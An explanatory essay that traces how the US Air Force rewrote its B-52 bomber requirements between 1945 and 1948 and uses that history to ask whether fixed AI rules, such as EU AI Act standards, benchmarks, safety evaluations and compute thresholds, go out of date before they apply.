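# The B-52's rewritten requirements and whether fixed AI safety standards go out of date before they apply

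## How requirements and safety standards go out of date

Governments and armed forces often have to write down what a new technology must do, or must never do, before it exists. The rule may no longer fit by the time it applies, which can be years later. The B-52, an American heavy bomber, is a well-known case. Between November 1945 and December 1948 the US Air Force repeatedly rewrote its requirements for the aircraft, and its officers judged some of the paper designs obsolete before anyone had built one. Those designs had propellers, and the jet bomber that replaced them entered service in February 1955 and still flies. According to the Air Force Declassification Office's *Early Jet Testing and B-52 Development*, no other American fixed-wing military aircraft has been in continuous operation for so long.

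The European Union's 2024 AI Act ran into a related problem. Its duties for "high-risk" AI systems (safety components of certain products, and systems for listed sensitive uses such as biometrics) were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The technical standards that companies could have used to learn how to comply were not ready. In July 2026 legislators postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

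The tests, standards and legal thresholds that governments and companies now set for AI may suffer the same mismatch as the Air Force's requirements, depending on the type of rule and how it fails.

### Requirements, designs and engines

In the Air Force of the 1940s, which was part of the Army until 1947, the headquarters officers in Washington, known as the Air Staff, set the requirement for a new aircraft. They issued it as a list of "military characteristics", the formal statement of the performance the aircraft must have. Air Materiel Command (AMC), the engineering and buying organisation at Wright Field in Ohio, turned the requirement into instructions for manufacturers and assessed their proposals. Boeing, which won the bomber contract in 1946, submitted designs, each with its own model number.

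According to Mandeles's history of the B-52 and jet propulsion, the Air Staff's first requirement was dated 23 November 1945. The Air Staff wanted a bomber with an operating radius (the distance it can fly out and still return) of 5,000 miles, a speed of 300 miles per hour at 35,000 feet, a bomb load of at least 10,000 pounds, armour, and a crew of five plus gunners and a relief crew. These requirements conflicted, because distance needs fuel, and fuel, guns and crew all add weight. AMC's figures from October 1946 put the bare airframe at only 29 per cent of a loaded bomber's weight. The rest was engines, fuel, equipment, guns and bombs, all of which followed from the requirement. At an acceptable cruising speed, a bomber with a 5,000-mile radius would have weighed almost 500,000 pounds, too much for the airfields of the day.

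A requirement can go out of date while the design made to meet it stays the same. Boeing's Model 464-29 matched the requirement that the Air Staff put forward in June 1947, but the same design was far too slow for the one that followed in December.

The engines caused much of the trouble. *The B-52's First Flight* (Rusnak, 2026) explains that a jet engine compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and ejects the hot gas past a turbine, which drives the compressor. In a turbojet, the exhaust alone pushes the aircraft forward. In a turboprop, the turbine also turns a propeller through a reduction gear, which is needed because propellers work efficiently only at much lower speeds than turbines. Turbojets were faster, but in the 1940s they wore out quickly and burned far more fuel.

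Air Force planners in 1945 therefore ruled out jets for an intercontinental bomber. That judgment was sound for the engines of 1945, but it no longer held by late 1948, when Boeing drew the eight-jet design that became the B-52. Turboprops were supposedly the safer choice, but Mandeles notes that none was in service even by the middle of 1949.

### Standards, tests and thresholds

European AI law has a layer of technical standards beneath the legal requirements, which the Air Force did not have. Legislators state general duties, such as that a high-risk system be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process. The Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Their joint committee, with experts from industry, academia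 and wider society, drafts the standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if it complies, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, a firm that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats the firm as compliant unless an authority can prove otherwise. Firms may show compliance some other way, but they then carry the burden of proof. A missing standard therefore leaves firms with that burden even when the law itself is complete. The Commission cannot always use an existing standard to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, helps an organisation manage its use of AI, but its goals and definitions differ from those of the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard on quality management.

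Standards often rely on tests such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that AI researchers use to score and compare models. For example, a benchmark might have 500 math problems with known answers, of which one model solves 310 and a newer one solves 420. Once all the best models solve about 490, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between them. The remaining differences of a few points may be due to luck or mistakes in the answer key.

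A safety evaluation is meant to show whether a model has a dangerous ability or behaves safely. For example, testers might have a model try to break into a computer network without human help. If the model makes no progress, and the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance, they have some reason to think the danger has not yet arrived. Once models complete every task, testers can no longer draw that reassurance from the test. The models may still not be dangerous, since the test network was probably simpler than a real one, but someone now has to build a harder test.

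The usual threshold in AI law is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer owes extra duties. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. But lawmakers are worried about what a model can do, and computation is only an indirect measure of that.

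Suppose a dangerous ability takes exactly the threshold amount of computation today, and better methods halve the amount needed every year. After three years, a developer could reach the same ability with an eighth of the computation and would not have to meet the standard. If computation also became cheaper, ordinary products that worry nobody would start to exceed the threshold. The threshold would then be too high to cover the dangerous ability and too low to exclude those products.

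### Late, stale and misdirected rules

"Out of date" covers several kinds of failure. A late rule is not ready when people need it. A stale rule was once right but no longer fits the technology. A misdirected rule was aimed at the wrong thing from the start. The reasons European legislators gave for amending the AI Act in 2026 include an example of each.

The harmonised standards were late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 but did not cite one in the Official Journal until October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The others were still in development that month, according to the updated version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), so nobody could yet say that their contents had gone out of date.

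By the legislators' own account, the Act's list of banned practices went out of date. In 2026 they added AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, which set out the reasons for it, cite "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems. But cruder software of this kind existed before 2024, so perhaps the list was incomplete from the start.

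The definition of a "safety component" is a clearer case of misdirection. Whether an AI system counts as high-risk can depend on this phrase, and the legislators concluded that their 2024 wording was too unclear and risked extending the high-risk class further than the risks justified. They have clarified that the definition excludes functions such as user assistance, convenience and performance optimisation. The wording was unclear from the start, and advances in AI had not made it worse.

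Postponing duties is reasonable when standards are late, but it doesn't fix a rule aimed at the wrong thing, and it gives a finished text more time to go out of date. By December 2027, when the first of the postponed duties apply, more than four and a half years will have passed since the Commission's original request for standards. The B-52 entered service over nine years after its first requirement, and the Air Force spent the early years rewriting that requirement. If it had kept the 1945 text fixed and waited for someone to meet it, the delay would have produced a worse aircraft.

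### Performance targets and safety floors

The B-52's requirements and an AI safety standard also serve different purposes, and a comparison that ignores this is misleading. The 300 miles per hour requested in 1945 was a performance target, which a buyer is glad to see a manufacturer exceed, whereas a safety standard sets a minimum that a product must not fall below.

When technology advances quickly, a fixed target tends to become too easy. The early production B-52 could reach 546 knots (about 630 miles per hour), more than double the 300 miles per hour required in 1945. A bomber delivered in 1955 that flew at 300 miles per hour would have met the original speed requirement but been useless to the Air Force. The numbers in one requirement can also go out of date in different directions. By December 1947 the Air Force had raised the required cruising speed to 500 miles per hour but cut the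 required radius from 5,000 miles to roughly 3,000 (a range of 8,000 miles). Refuelling in the air could make up part of the difference.

The more likely problem with a minimum standard is that it becomes too weak, because the hazard grows while the safeguard stays the same. For example, a filter that stopped the misuse possible with one generation of AI models may not stop the misuse possible with the next.

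A floor can also become irrelevant when products still meet it but the danger comes from somewhere else. The Air Staff's 1945 requirement included such a floor, asking for armour and defensive guns as well as speed and radius. Rusnak counts "the fallacy of the self-defending bomber" among the lessons of the air war over Germany. By October 1948 Colonel Henry Warden, who ran bomber development at Wright Field, had concluded that a bomber's survival on the way to its target depended on speed. A slow aircraft with all the guns and armour the Air Staff had asked for would have met the floor, but enemy fighters would have shot it down.

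A failed target is also easier to notice than a failed floor, because a buyer can compare a new design with the alternatives. The Air Force was about to put the B-36 bomber into service, so its officers could ask why they should pay for a successor that was hardly better. When a floor is too weak, every product passes, which looks like success from the outside, and the problem can go unnoticed until there is an accident or somebody deliberately tries to defeat the safeguard.

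Some minimum standards go out of date more slowly because of how they are worded. The EU's new ban on abusive image generators sets no numerical threshold. When a system isn't meant to produce such material but foreseeably could, the provider's safeguards count as adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. This standard rises as the available safeguards improve, but it gives less certainty, because a company can't check a figure to know whether it complies, and an authority has to work out what the state of the art was in each case.

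### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence can settle how often rules fail in these ways, or how quickly. An archive case like the B-52 shows a mechanism. Mandeles studied the memoranda and found that two groups disagreed. Air Staff officers, who also had to persuade Congress that the Air Force and not the Navy should carry out atomic attack, kept revising what the bomber must do. AMC officers stood by Boeing's designs and expected to improve the aircraft once it was in service. He argues that this friction stopped the Air Force from settling too early on a poor design. His argument is persuasive for the B-52 but is weak evidence about whether rewriting a requirement usually ends well, because historians are drawn to the B-52 by its success and write fewer books about programmes that failed through repeated revision.

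Researchers have to compare many programmes, including failed ones, to learn how often rewriting requirements helps or harms. Such a comparison is less reliable for showing whether the rewriting caused the outcome, since a programme may change its requirements because it is already in trouble.

Studies of AI tests can measure how quickly the tests go out of date, for example by counting the months before the best models saturate a benchmark. That rate may not apply to safety evaluations, and is even less likely to apply to the wording of a law. For laws and company policies, there is a dated record of what an institution promised, what it later changed and the reason it gave, though stated reasons deserve some caution. The EU's legislators cited missing standards when they postponed the high-risk duties. The standards were missing, but Niestadt also reports that business groups had been pressing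 for a later date while civil society groups objected.

The compute threshold example is theoretical. It assumes that the computation a developer needs halves every year, so after three years the developer needs only an eighth as much. The arithmetic is correct, but the halving rate is invented, and only measurement could provide a real one.

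## How the B-52's requirements were rewritten, 1945 to 1948

The Air Force issued three formal requirements for its new heavy bomber, in November 1945, June 1947 and December 1947, and revised the last at least twice in 1948. In between, its officers circulated committee reports and study requests, some of which changed the bomber more than the formal requirements did. Boeing responded with a series of paper designs. All of them had propellers until July 1948, and none of the propeller designs got further than a mock-up.

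The table lists each requirement with the aircraft designed in response. Weights are for a fully loaded aircraft, and distances are in ordinary (statute) miles. Most of the figures come from a timeline by Mandeles.

| Date and kind of demand | Speed | Distance | Weight | Boeing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 1945, first requirement | 300 mph | 5,000-mile radius | No figure | Model 462: six turboprops, 3,110-mile radius, 360,000 or 400,000 lb |
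| Autumn 1946, Air Staff objections | No new figure | No new figure | Lighter than Model 462 | Model 464: four turboprops, 230,000 lb |
| December 1946, study request | 400 mph | 12,000-mile range | Up to 480,000 lb | Model 464-17: four turboprops, about 420 mph, 400,000 lb |
| 23 June 1947, second requirement | 420 mph | 5,000-mile radius | No figure | Model 464-29: turboprops, 455 mph, 5,000-mile radius, 400,000 lb |
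| October 1947, committee proposal | 550 mph | 8,000-mile range | No figure | None |
| 8 December 1947, third requirement | 500 mph | 8,000-mile range | About 300,000 lb | Model 464-35: turboprops, 500 mph, 8,000-mile range, 280,000 to 300,000 lb |
| March 1948, revision | Over 500 mph, ideally 550 | 8,000-mile range | No new figure | Model 464-35 again |
| 1948, disputed revision | 445 mph | 11,635-mile range | 360,000 lb | None |
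| May 1948, question about jets | No new figure | No new figure | No new figure | Model 464-40: turbojets, 536 mph, 6,750-mile range, 280,000 lb |
| October 1948, AMC's request for a jet | No new figure | No new figure | No new figure | Model 464-49: eight turbojets, 560 to 572 mph, 330,000 lb |
| 15 December 1948, revision | 513 mph | 6,909-mile range | 280,000 lb | None (Model 464-49 already existed) |

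The speeds are not all of the same kind. The 420 mph of June 1947 was an average over the mission, the 500 mph of December 1947 was a cruising speed, and the 513 mph of December 1948 was a maximum speed.

### Too heavy for the airfields

Boeing, Martin and Consolidated Vultee bid for the bomber in early 1946. The Air Force had invited them to use "the greatest possible latitude in design", and Colonel George Price, who ran AMC's aircraft projects, regarded the required performance as a distant goal because no adequate engines existed. Boeing won in June with Model 462, a straight-winged aircraft with six turboprops. Its predicted radius was 3,110 miles, and the requirement was 5,000. The Air Force accepted the shortfall because, in its experience, manufacturers could close such gaps during development.

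By September, Air Staff officers were objecting to the size of Model 462 and doubted that existing airfields could support it. One account gives its weight as 360,000 pounds, while Mandeles's *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* gives 400,000. Each figure is consistent with the other weights in its account, so comparing them doesn't show which is right. At either weight, Model 462 was more than twice as heavy as the wartime B-29, which weighed at most 140,000 pounds, and well above the 311,000 pounds of the first B-36s.

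Major General Earle Partridge, who ran operations and training on the Air Staff, added that the range was too short. The Air Staff therefore wanted a lighter bomber with a longer range. Boeing's next design, Model 464, mainly reduced the weight. It had four turboprops instead of six and weighed 230,000 pounds loaded. Brigadier General Laurence Craigie, the head of AMC's Engineering Division, recommended it on 26 November 1946. The next day, a meeting in Washington between Air Staff generals and Boeing changed the plans for the bomber.

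### The atomic mission

Major General Curtis LeMay, the Air Staff's deputy chief for research and development, was also involved in planning the use of atomic bombs. He told the meeting he wanted a small force, about one wing, that could strike from North America if the United States lost its overseas bases at the start of a war. He was willing to give up most of the conventional bomb load, all the guns except those in the tail, and part of the crew, but not range. The bomber had to fly 5,000 miles out and 5,000 miles back with 2,000 miles in reserve, a total of 12,000 miles.

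In December the Air Force asked Boeing for studies of an aircraft with that range, a speed of 400 mph and a weight of up to 480,000 pounds. Two months earlier, its officers had complained about the "monstrous size" of a lighter aircraft. They were willing to accept the weight again because of the atomic mission, although the airfields were no stronger.

Boeing responded in January 1947 with two similar four-engined designs of about 400,000 pounds. Model 464-16 could carry only a 10,000-pound atomic bomb, and Model 464-17 could carry up to 90,000 pounds of conventional bombs. The Air Force would not pay for two new bombers, so it chose Model 464-17, which crews could load with conventional bombs or strip down for a long-range atomic attack.

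The atomic mission also made the requirement harder to write. Because of wartime secrecy, the officers planning the bomber had little reliable information about the weapon it would carry. LeMay could not officially learn the size of the atomic stockpile until about August 1947. Designers needed the bomb's dimensions to size the bomb bay, and a late change in one measurement forced them to reconsider others. After the December 1947 requirement, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bombs, indicated that future bombs might be 12 inches wider and almost 5,000 pounds heavier. The 10,000-pound payload, one of the few numbers unchanged since 1945, could therefore have gone out of date too.

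Rivalry with the Navy made it harder for the Air Staff to compromise on range. At the November 1946 meeting, Boeing had suggested building a fast medium bomber first and leaving the 5,000-mile aircraft until later. The officers refused because they thought a heavy bomber would win political support more easily. They feared that the Navy would use any shortfall in the B-52's performance to claim part of the atomic mission. Admiral Chester Nimitz made a similar argument in January 1948, when he retired as head of the Navy. He said that an effective intercontinental bomber force was still several years away and that aircraft carriers should supplement the Air Force until then. But Mandeles calls the Air Staff's competition with the Navy "unexpressed", so its effect on any particular figure in the requirements is an inference.

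### The requirement of June 1947

The Air Staff replaced the 1945 requirement on 23 June 1947. The new text listed "minimum acceptable" figures, including an average speed of 420 mph over a 5,000-mile radius with a 10,000-pound bomb. The bomber also had to clear a 50-foot obstacle within 7,500 feet of starting its take-off. Model 464-17 fell short on range. A refined version, Model 464-29, roughly matched the requirement on paper, with a cruising speed of 455 mph.

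Accounts differ on whether the requirement or the design came first. In one account, Boeing drew Model 464-29 in mid-1947, after the Air Force had shelved Model 464-17. Mandeles dates the design to March. March is better supported, because he cites an Air Staff memorandum of 21 April that criticised the design's predicted range. If March is right, the Air Staff already had a design that roughly met its "minimum acceptable" figures when it set them. That would make the match in June weaker evidence that Boeing could build whatever the Air Staff asked for.

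On the day the Air Staff issued the requirement, AMC finished a memorandum explaining why the range was so hard to achieve. The turboprop B-52 was already so large that even a big increase in size would add little range. A bomber burns fuel partly to carry the fuel it will need later, so each extra ton of fuel adds less distance than the one before. The extra fuel also needs a bigger wing and a stronger structure, which add more weight.

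Major General E. M. Powers, who handled materiel on the Air Staff, concluded that a B-52 only 2 per cent overweight would miss its goals for speed, range and payload by a wide margin. He relied on studies by RAND, then a research project at the Douglas Aircraft Company. AMC replied that RAND's assumptions were too simple. Douglas's chief engineer had already conceded in May that RAND had not allowed for different cruising speeds, and that the disagreement with Boeing's figures disappeared once it did.

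In July LeMay told AMC to look at other ways of delivering an atomic bomb, including pilotless aircraft and one-way flights that would end with the crew landing in friendly territory or ditching at sea. He treated the B-52 as only one possible way to carry out a fixed mission.

### Who called the bomber obsolete

Accounts also conflict over who first called the bomber obsolete. In one, Craigie decided in mid-1947 that Model 464-17 would improve little on a later version of the B-36 and would quite likely be obsolete before completion. But Mandeles cites a letter of 11 July 1947 in which Craigie defended the B-52. Craigie admitted that it would probably fall short of the 5,000-mile radius at first but expected later models to reach it. He added that the Air Force would have cancelled both the B-29 and the B-36 if it had judged them on their paper designs.

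The dated letter is better evidence of what Craigie thought that July than the account that has him doubting the bomber in mid-1947. That account may date his doubts a few months too early. He moved from AMC to the Air Staff that autumn, and by November he was recommending that the Air Force stop spending money on Model 464-29. His change of mind fits the split between AMC and the Air Staff.

On 28 November 1947 Colonel J. S. Holtoner, who ran the Air Staff's aircraft branch, recommended cancelling Model 464-29. He thought it was too large and heavy, could not reach its planned range with the intended engines, and would be obsolete before Boeing finished it. The design was only eight months old by Mandeles's dating, but the Air Staff now wanted a much faster bomber.

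### Speed in place of range

In the autumn of 1947 a committee of Air Force officers reviewed the case for a heavy bomber. They concluded that speed and altitude mattered most for an aircraft carrying an atomic bomb, especially over enemy territory. In October they proposed a cruising speed of 550 mph, a range of 8,000 miles, and a crew of only five, including the gunner.

Aerial refuelling made the shorter range acceptable. A tanker could refuel the bomber in safe airspace on the way to the target, so the bomber no longer had to take off with all the fuel for the trip. With the 2,000-mile reserve LeMay had asked for, an 8,000-mile range left 6,000 miles of flying, enough to reach a target 3,000 miles away and return. An officer at Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would fly the bomber, calculated that one refuelling would extend this to targets 5,000 miles away.

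LeMay, who had insisted on the 5,000-mile radius, had left to command the Air Force in Europe, and Mandeles thinks his absence also made it easier for the others to agree on a shorter one. The committee meant its figures partly as a starting point for negotiation. Its members expected their superiors to reject the 550 mph speed and were prepared to be flexible about it.

Studies by AMC and RAND then showed that a bomber could fly 8,000 miles only if it cruised at no more than about 500 mph. On 1 December Air Staff and AMC generals considered a report by Courtland Perkins, a civilian consultant, who found Model 464-29 too slow and too expensive. He recommended replacing it with a bomber that cruised at 500 mph, had a range of 8,000 miles and weighed less than 300,000 pounds. The generals agreed unanimously to stop spending money on Model 464-29. On 8 December the Air Force ruled the model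 out by adopting a requirement similar to Perkins's recommendation.

### The contract cancelled and restored

The Air Staff now had to decide whether Boeing should keep the contract. AMC said that Boeing was the best-qualified firm and that a new competition would waste time and about $4 million. Air Staff officers replied that if Boeing was the best, it would win again with little delay, since it had already done much of the work. They also worried that giving Boeing a contract for a substantially different aircraft without a competition would look like favouritism.

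On 11 December 1947 Lieutenant General Howard Craig, the Air Staff's deputy chief for materiel (a different man from Craigie), ordered AMC to cancel the contract. Before AMC did so, Boeing's president, William Allen, protested to Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force. Allen argued that a new competition would delay the government even if Boeing won, and would also cost it money if Boeing lost. He also complained that rival firms would profit from Boeing's progress.

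Mandeles dates the reversal to 26 January 1948, when Symington ordered the Air Force to reinstate the contract. The argument continued for some weeks because several officers preferred Northrop's Flying Wing, an aircraft with no conventional fuselage or tail. AMC's engineers objected that it was unstable at high speed and that Northrop had underestimated the space needed for military equipment.

In February Brigadier General Donald Putt, then on the Air Staff, pointed out that nobody had settled when the Air Force needed the bomber. He wrote that if time was critical, the Air Force should continue with Boeing, and if not, it should hold a competition and get a more advanced design. The longer the Air Force waited to commit, the more advanced the aircraft would be, but the later it would arrive.

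In March the Air Force told Boeing that it would amend the contract to fit the December 1947 requirement. Boeing responded with Model 464-35, another turboprop, with a predicted speed of 500 mph and a range of about 8,000 miles. That month the Air Force also revised the requirement, keeping the range but raising the operating altitude to 40,000 feet and asking for a speed above 500 mph, ideally 550 mph.

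Partridge was not convinced, and on 15 June 1948 he complained that the Air Force was getting the B-52 Boeing wanted to build rather than the one the Air Force wanted. Model 464-35 looked to him like the Model 464 that the Air Force had rejected in 1946, or "the old B-52 with a new coat of paint". He suspected that Boeing had kept the contract by promising performance it could not deliver. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because Model 464-35 was meant to be considerably faster than the 1946 aircraft. But he had reason to distrust the promised performance, which depended on an engine still in development.

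Accounts conflict again over whether the Air Force considered a heavier and slower bomber that year. One lists a revised 1948 requirement for a 360,000-pound aircraft with an average speed of 445 mph and a range of 11,635 miles. Mandeles cites letters suggesting that the weight, at least, was a mistake. AMC had printed 360,000 pounds in a summary of aircraft characteristics dated 15 May. Craigie had heard 285,000 to 300,000 pounds from Boeing, and on 30 June he asked AMC which figure to believe. AMC replied on 19 July that the summary was wrong and the correct weight was 280,000 pounds. But an error in the weight would not explain the lower speed and longer range. Somebody may have proposed such an aircraft, or the speed and range may have come from the same faulty summary.

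### What jet engines cost in range

By the spring of 1948 the turboprop was in trouble. At the beginning of 1947 Wright Aeronautical had not started building any of the engine's components. That year, the engine and a backup took about 60 per cent of the Air Force's budget for engine development. The propeller was a separate project, which Air Materiel Command (AMC) expected to take at least 22 months even without delays. In late 1948 Wright and the propeller companies were still arguing about how to combine the engine and the propeller.

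Small changes to the engine also had large effects on the aircraft. When Wright's engineers proposed lengthening the engine housings by 26 inches, the predicted range of Model 464-35 fell by 355 miles and its cruising speed by 3 mph.

Colonel Warden, AMC's bomber chief, had been looking for an alternative since the previous year. On 2 December 1947 he told doubtful Air Staff officers that turbojets were more feasible than turboprops at about 500 mph, unless propellers improved. Without the Air Staff's knowledge, he also urged the engine company Pratt & Whitney to work on a turbine that could either drive a propeller or serve as a pure turbojet.

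In May 1948 the Air Force asked Boeing whether it could fit jet engines to the B-52. Boeing replied in July with Model 464-40, which had nearly the same airframe and wing as Model 464-35 but used Westinghouse J40 turbojets. Because so little else changed, a comparison of the two designs gives a good idea of what jet engines would have cost at the time. Mandeles reproduces Boeing's figures:

| Predicted performance | Turboprop, Model 464-35 | Turbojet, Model 464-40 |
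|---|---|---|
| Range, with 4,000 miles flown at high speed | 8,000 miles | 6,750 miles |
| High speed at 35,000 feet | 500 mph | 536 mph |
| Cruising speed for longest range | 464 mph | 483 mph |
| Maximum altitude at target weight | 42,000 feet | 45,200 feet |
| External fuel and tanks | None | 13,000 lb |
| Weight after refuelling | 280,000 lb | 280,000 lb |

The jet was about 7 per cent faster than the turboprop, but its range was about 16 per cent shorter, even with 13,000 pounds of external fuel and tanks. It would have crossed 4,000 miles of enemy territory in just under seven and a half hours instead of eight. If both aircraft kept a 2,000-mile reserve, the jet's radius would have been 2,375 miles, compared with 3,000 for the turboprop.

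The turboprop could reach more distant targets, but the jet's speed gave it a better chance of surviving the trip. Aerial refuelling favoured the jet, because a tanker could make up for some of its missing range, while nothing comparable could make the turboprop faster. Boeing's project engineer thought the loss of range was reasonable in return for the higher speed, ceiling and rate of climb.

Craig disagreed, writing in October 1948 that Model 464-35 was the only known way to combine long range with high speed. He expected jets to power heavy bombers eventually, but he did not think the Air Force could skip the turboprop stage, a prediction that proved wrong within two weeks.

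### The weekend in Dayton

In the popular version of what followed, six Boeing engineers designed the B-52 in a hotel suite in Dayton, Ohio, between a Friday and the following Monday. One of them left only to buy balsa wood, glue and paint at a hobby shop. According to History News Network's *Holden Withington, Last Living B-52 Designer, Dies at 94*, Warden studied their proposal and 14-inch model and announced, "This is the B-52." In Boeing's *B-52 Design Team "Dayton Weekend" Reenactment*, the caption to a photograph the engineers posed for later, Warden also asks for a jet on a Friday and gives them until Monday.

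Most of this happened, but the meeting with Warden was on Thursday, 21 October 1948. The engineers had come to Wright Field, near Dayton, for an inspection of the turboprop mock-up. Warden told them to abandon the turboprop and propose a pure jet. They telephoned him on Friday to say that a proposal would be ready on Monday. That Monday, 25 October, they brought him a 33-page proposal and a balsa model of Model 464-49.

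Contrary to the legend, the design built on existing work. Warden had argued for jets ten months earlier, and Boeing had finished its study of a jet-powered B-52 in July. Rusnak points out that over that weekend the engineers scaled up ideas Boeing had already developed and tested, particularly for the XB-55, another bomber project, and the B-47, a medium jet bomber.

Much of the design came from the B-47, which had swept-back wings with engines hung beneath them in pods. Sweeping the wings back reduces the sharp rise in drag as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Model 464-49 had wings swept at 35 degrees and eight engines in four pairs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Reach of the Stratojet* describes how the B-47's layout spread to later bombers, tankers and most of the world's commercial jets.

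The B-47 also gave Boeing flight measurements. The experimental version had only 75 per cent of the drag its designers had predicted, and they had thought the prediction was optimistic. In level flight a jet's thrust equals its drag, and its fuel use rises roughly in line with thrust. Other things being equal, a quarter less drag means about a quarter less fuel per mile, so the same fuel takes the aircraft about a third further. The Air Staff's complaint about jets had always been their fuel consumption, and its earlier estimates could not have included this result.

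In October 1948, Warden was replacing one unfinished engine with another. Model 464-49 depended on Pratt & Whitney's J57 turbojet, which was not yet available and did not demonstrate its much better fuel consumption until 1949. He had more reason for confidence in the jet, since it needed no propeller or reduction gear and Boeing already had flight data on swept wings, but he could not have known that the J57 would succeed.

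He also acted without approval from his superiors. He authorised Boeing to stop work on Model 464-35 and begin Model 464-49, promised to find the money within a few months, and hoped that AMC and the Air Staff would support him. None of the Air Force's requirements had specified a type of engine, so he could change it without waiting for a new requirement.

### The requirement falls behind the aircraft

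On 15 December 1948, seven weeks after Boeing presented the jet, the Air Force revised its requirement again. The requirement was now for a 280,000-pound bomber with a maximum speed of 513 mph at 35,000 feet and a range of 6,909 miles. Boeing had already proposed a much faster aircraft. Mandeles gives a predicted top speed of 560 mph for the October design, and the figure was 572 mph when a board of senior officers reviewed the jet in January 1949. The board's figures also included an average speed of 520 mph, so Boeing expected the jet to cruise faster than the maximum speed in the requirement.

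The new jet was also 50,000 pounds heavier than the December revision allowed. The weight in the revision matches that of Models 464-35 and 464-40, which suggests that its drafters still had those earlier designs in mind. Until then, the requirement had usually changed first and Boeing had revised its design to catch up, but this time the requirement lagged behind the design.

The mismatch did little harm, because the senior officers decided in January to continue the B-52 as a turbojet under the existing contract and did not insist on 280,000 pounds.

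### From the contract to the first combat wing

The jet's main weakness was range. In late 1949, given the state of the J57 engine, officers expected a combat radius of only about 3,100 miles, and rival proposals put the programme at risk again. In November, Boeing responded with Model 464-67, a heavier version weighing 390,000 pounds, and predicted a radius of about 4,350 miles for aircraft built in 1953. LeMay, who now led Strategic Air Command, asked the board to accept it, and the board did in March 1950.

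LeMay kept pressing for production after the Korean War began that summer, arguing that the Air Force's forward bases were becoming more vulnerable. The Air Force's leaders approved production in January 1951 and signed a first contract for 13 aircraft on 14 February. The prototype flew in April 1952. Boeing finished only three of the 13 in their original form, and the Air Force used all three for testing.

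Strategic Air Command received its first B-52 on 29 June 1955, at the 93rd Bombardment Wing at Castle Air Force Base in California. The Air Force Declassification Office dates the bomber's entry into service to February of that year, but DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, notes that all earlier deliveries had gone to test units. June is therefore the better date for the bomber's arrival in a combat wing.

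The model that arrived at Castle weighed 420,000 pounds fully loaded. In 1946 the Air Staff had rejected the lighter Model 462, which weighed at most 400,000 pounds, as too heavy for its airfields. By the end of 1955 the Air Force had strengthened the runways and parking areas at Castle to take 450,000 pounds.

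## Whether changing requirements help or harm weapons programmes

The B-52 became a successful bomber after the Air Force repeatedly changed its requirements over three years. Historians disagree about whether the changes helped or the aircraft succeeded despite them. Other American aircraft of the period ran into trouble with fixed requirements, and at least one never got past changes to its requirements.

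### Explanations of the B-52's success

One explanation is that the B-52 succeeded almost entirely because of better engines. On this view, the project floundered for its first two years, until turbojets improved enough to power a long-range bomber. If that is right, the revisions to the requirements were mostly wasted effort, and the Air Force could have waited for the engine.

Lorell, Saunders and Levaux (1995), in *Bomber R&D since 1945*, a RAND history of American bomber development, also credit Pratt & Whitney's J57 engine with solving the speed problem. But the J57 also powered a rival bomber that failed. In 1950 Convair, the maker of the B-36, began designing a version of it with swept wings and J57s in pods beneath them, hoping the Air Force would prefer a bomber that shared much with the ones it already owned. The prototype, the YB-60, first flew in April 1952, three days after the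 B-52 prototype. The YB-60 was nearly 100 mph slower than the B-52, and the Air Force soon stopped testing it.

So a better engine was not enough, even with swept wings, because the rest of the airframe mattered too. Boeing's owed more to the B-47 than to any bomber of 1945. The changing requirements helped to stop the Air Force from building a worse airframe, though this doesn't prove that they produced the better one. In June 1947 AMC's engineers advised the Air Force to choose a configuration, avoid interrupting work on the engine and propeller, and have a prototype ready to fly in 1950. Boeing's president had already predicted a first flight in January 1950. If the Air Force had taken this advice, Boeing would probably have been well into building a straight-winged turboprop by October 1948, when Warden asked for a jet. Switching to a jet would then have meant scrapping a partly built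 aircraft as well as its drawings.

Mandeles gives the revisions more credit. He argues that the Air Staff and AMC each blocked the other's worst ideas. AMC was good at getting large numbers of aircraft built, which requires committing early to one design. Without the Air Staff's objections, it might have settled on a straight-winged propeller bomber. The Air Staff was drawn to more exotic proposals, such as Northrop's Flying Wing and small "parasite" fighters that a bomber would carry, release and recover in flight. AMC's criticism kept these from displacing the B-52.

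The arguments on both sides were often poor. Air Staff officers used RAND's studies to press for a new competition without noticing the faulty assumptions AMC had found in them. Their larger aim was a bomber that would help the Air Force politically. Mandeles thinks the exchange was still useful. In a single chain of command, each office summarises the evidence for the office above it, and the reasons for doubt tend to get left out. Because AMC could read the same studies and object, some of those reasons reached the decision-makers.

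The events of 1948 are hard to explain this way. By that summer the Air Force had largely settled the argument, but on the wrong aircraft. In April Boeing proposed to design, build and test two Model 464-35 turboprops for about $30 million, and in July the Air Force endorsed the plan. Some officers still disliked the design, but the programme was going ahead when Warden reopened the argument in October without his superiors' approval.

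Some of the evidence for a jet also came from outside the dispute. In 1947 AMC had organised a competition between jet medium bombers, in which the manufacturers built and flew their designs. The engineers learned how little drag the B-47 had by flying it, and they could not have learned this from two more years of memoranda between Washington and Wright Field.

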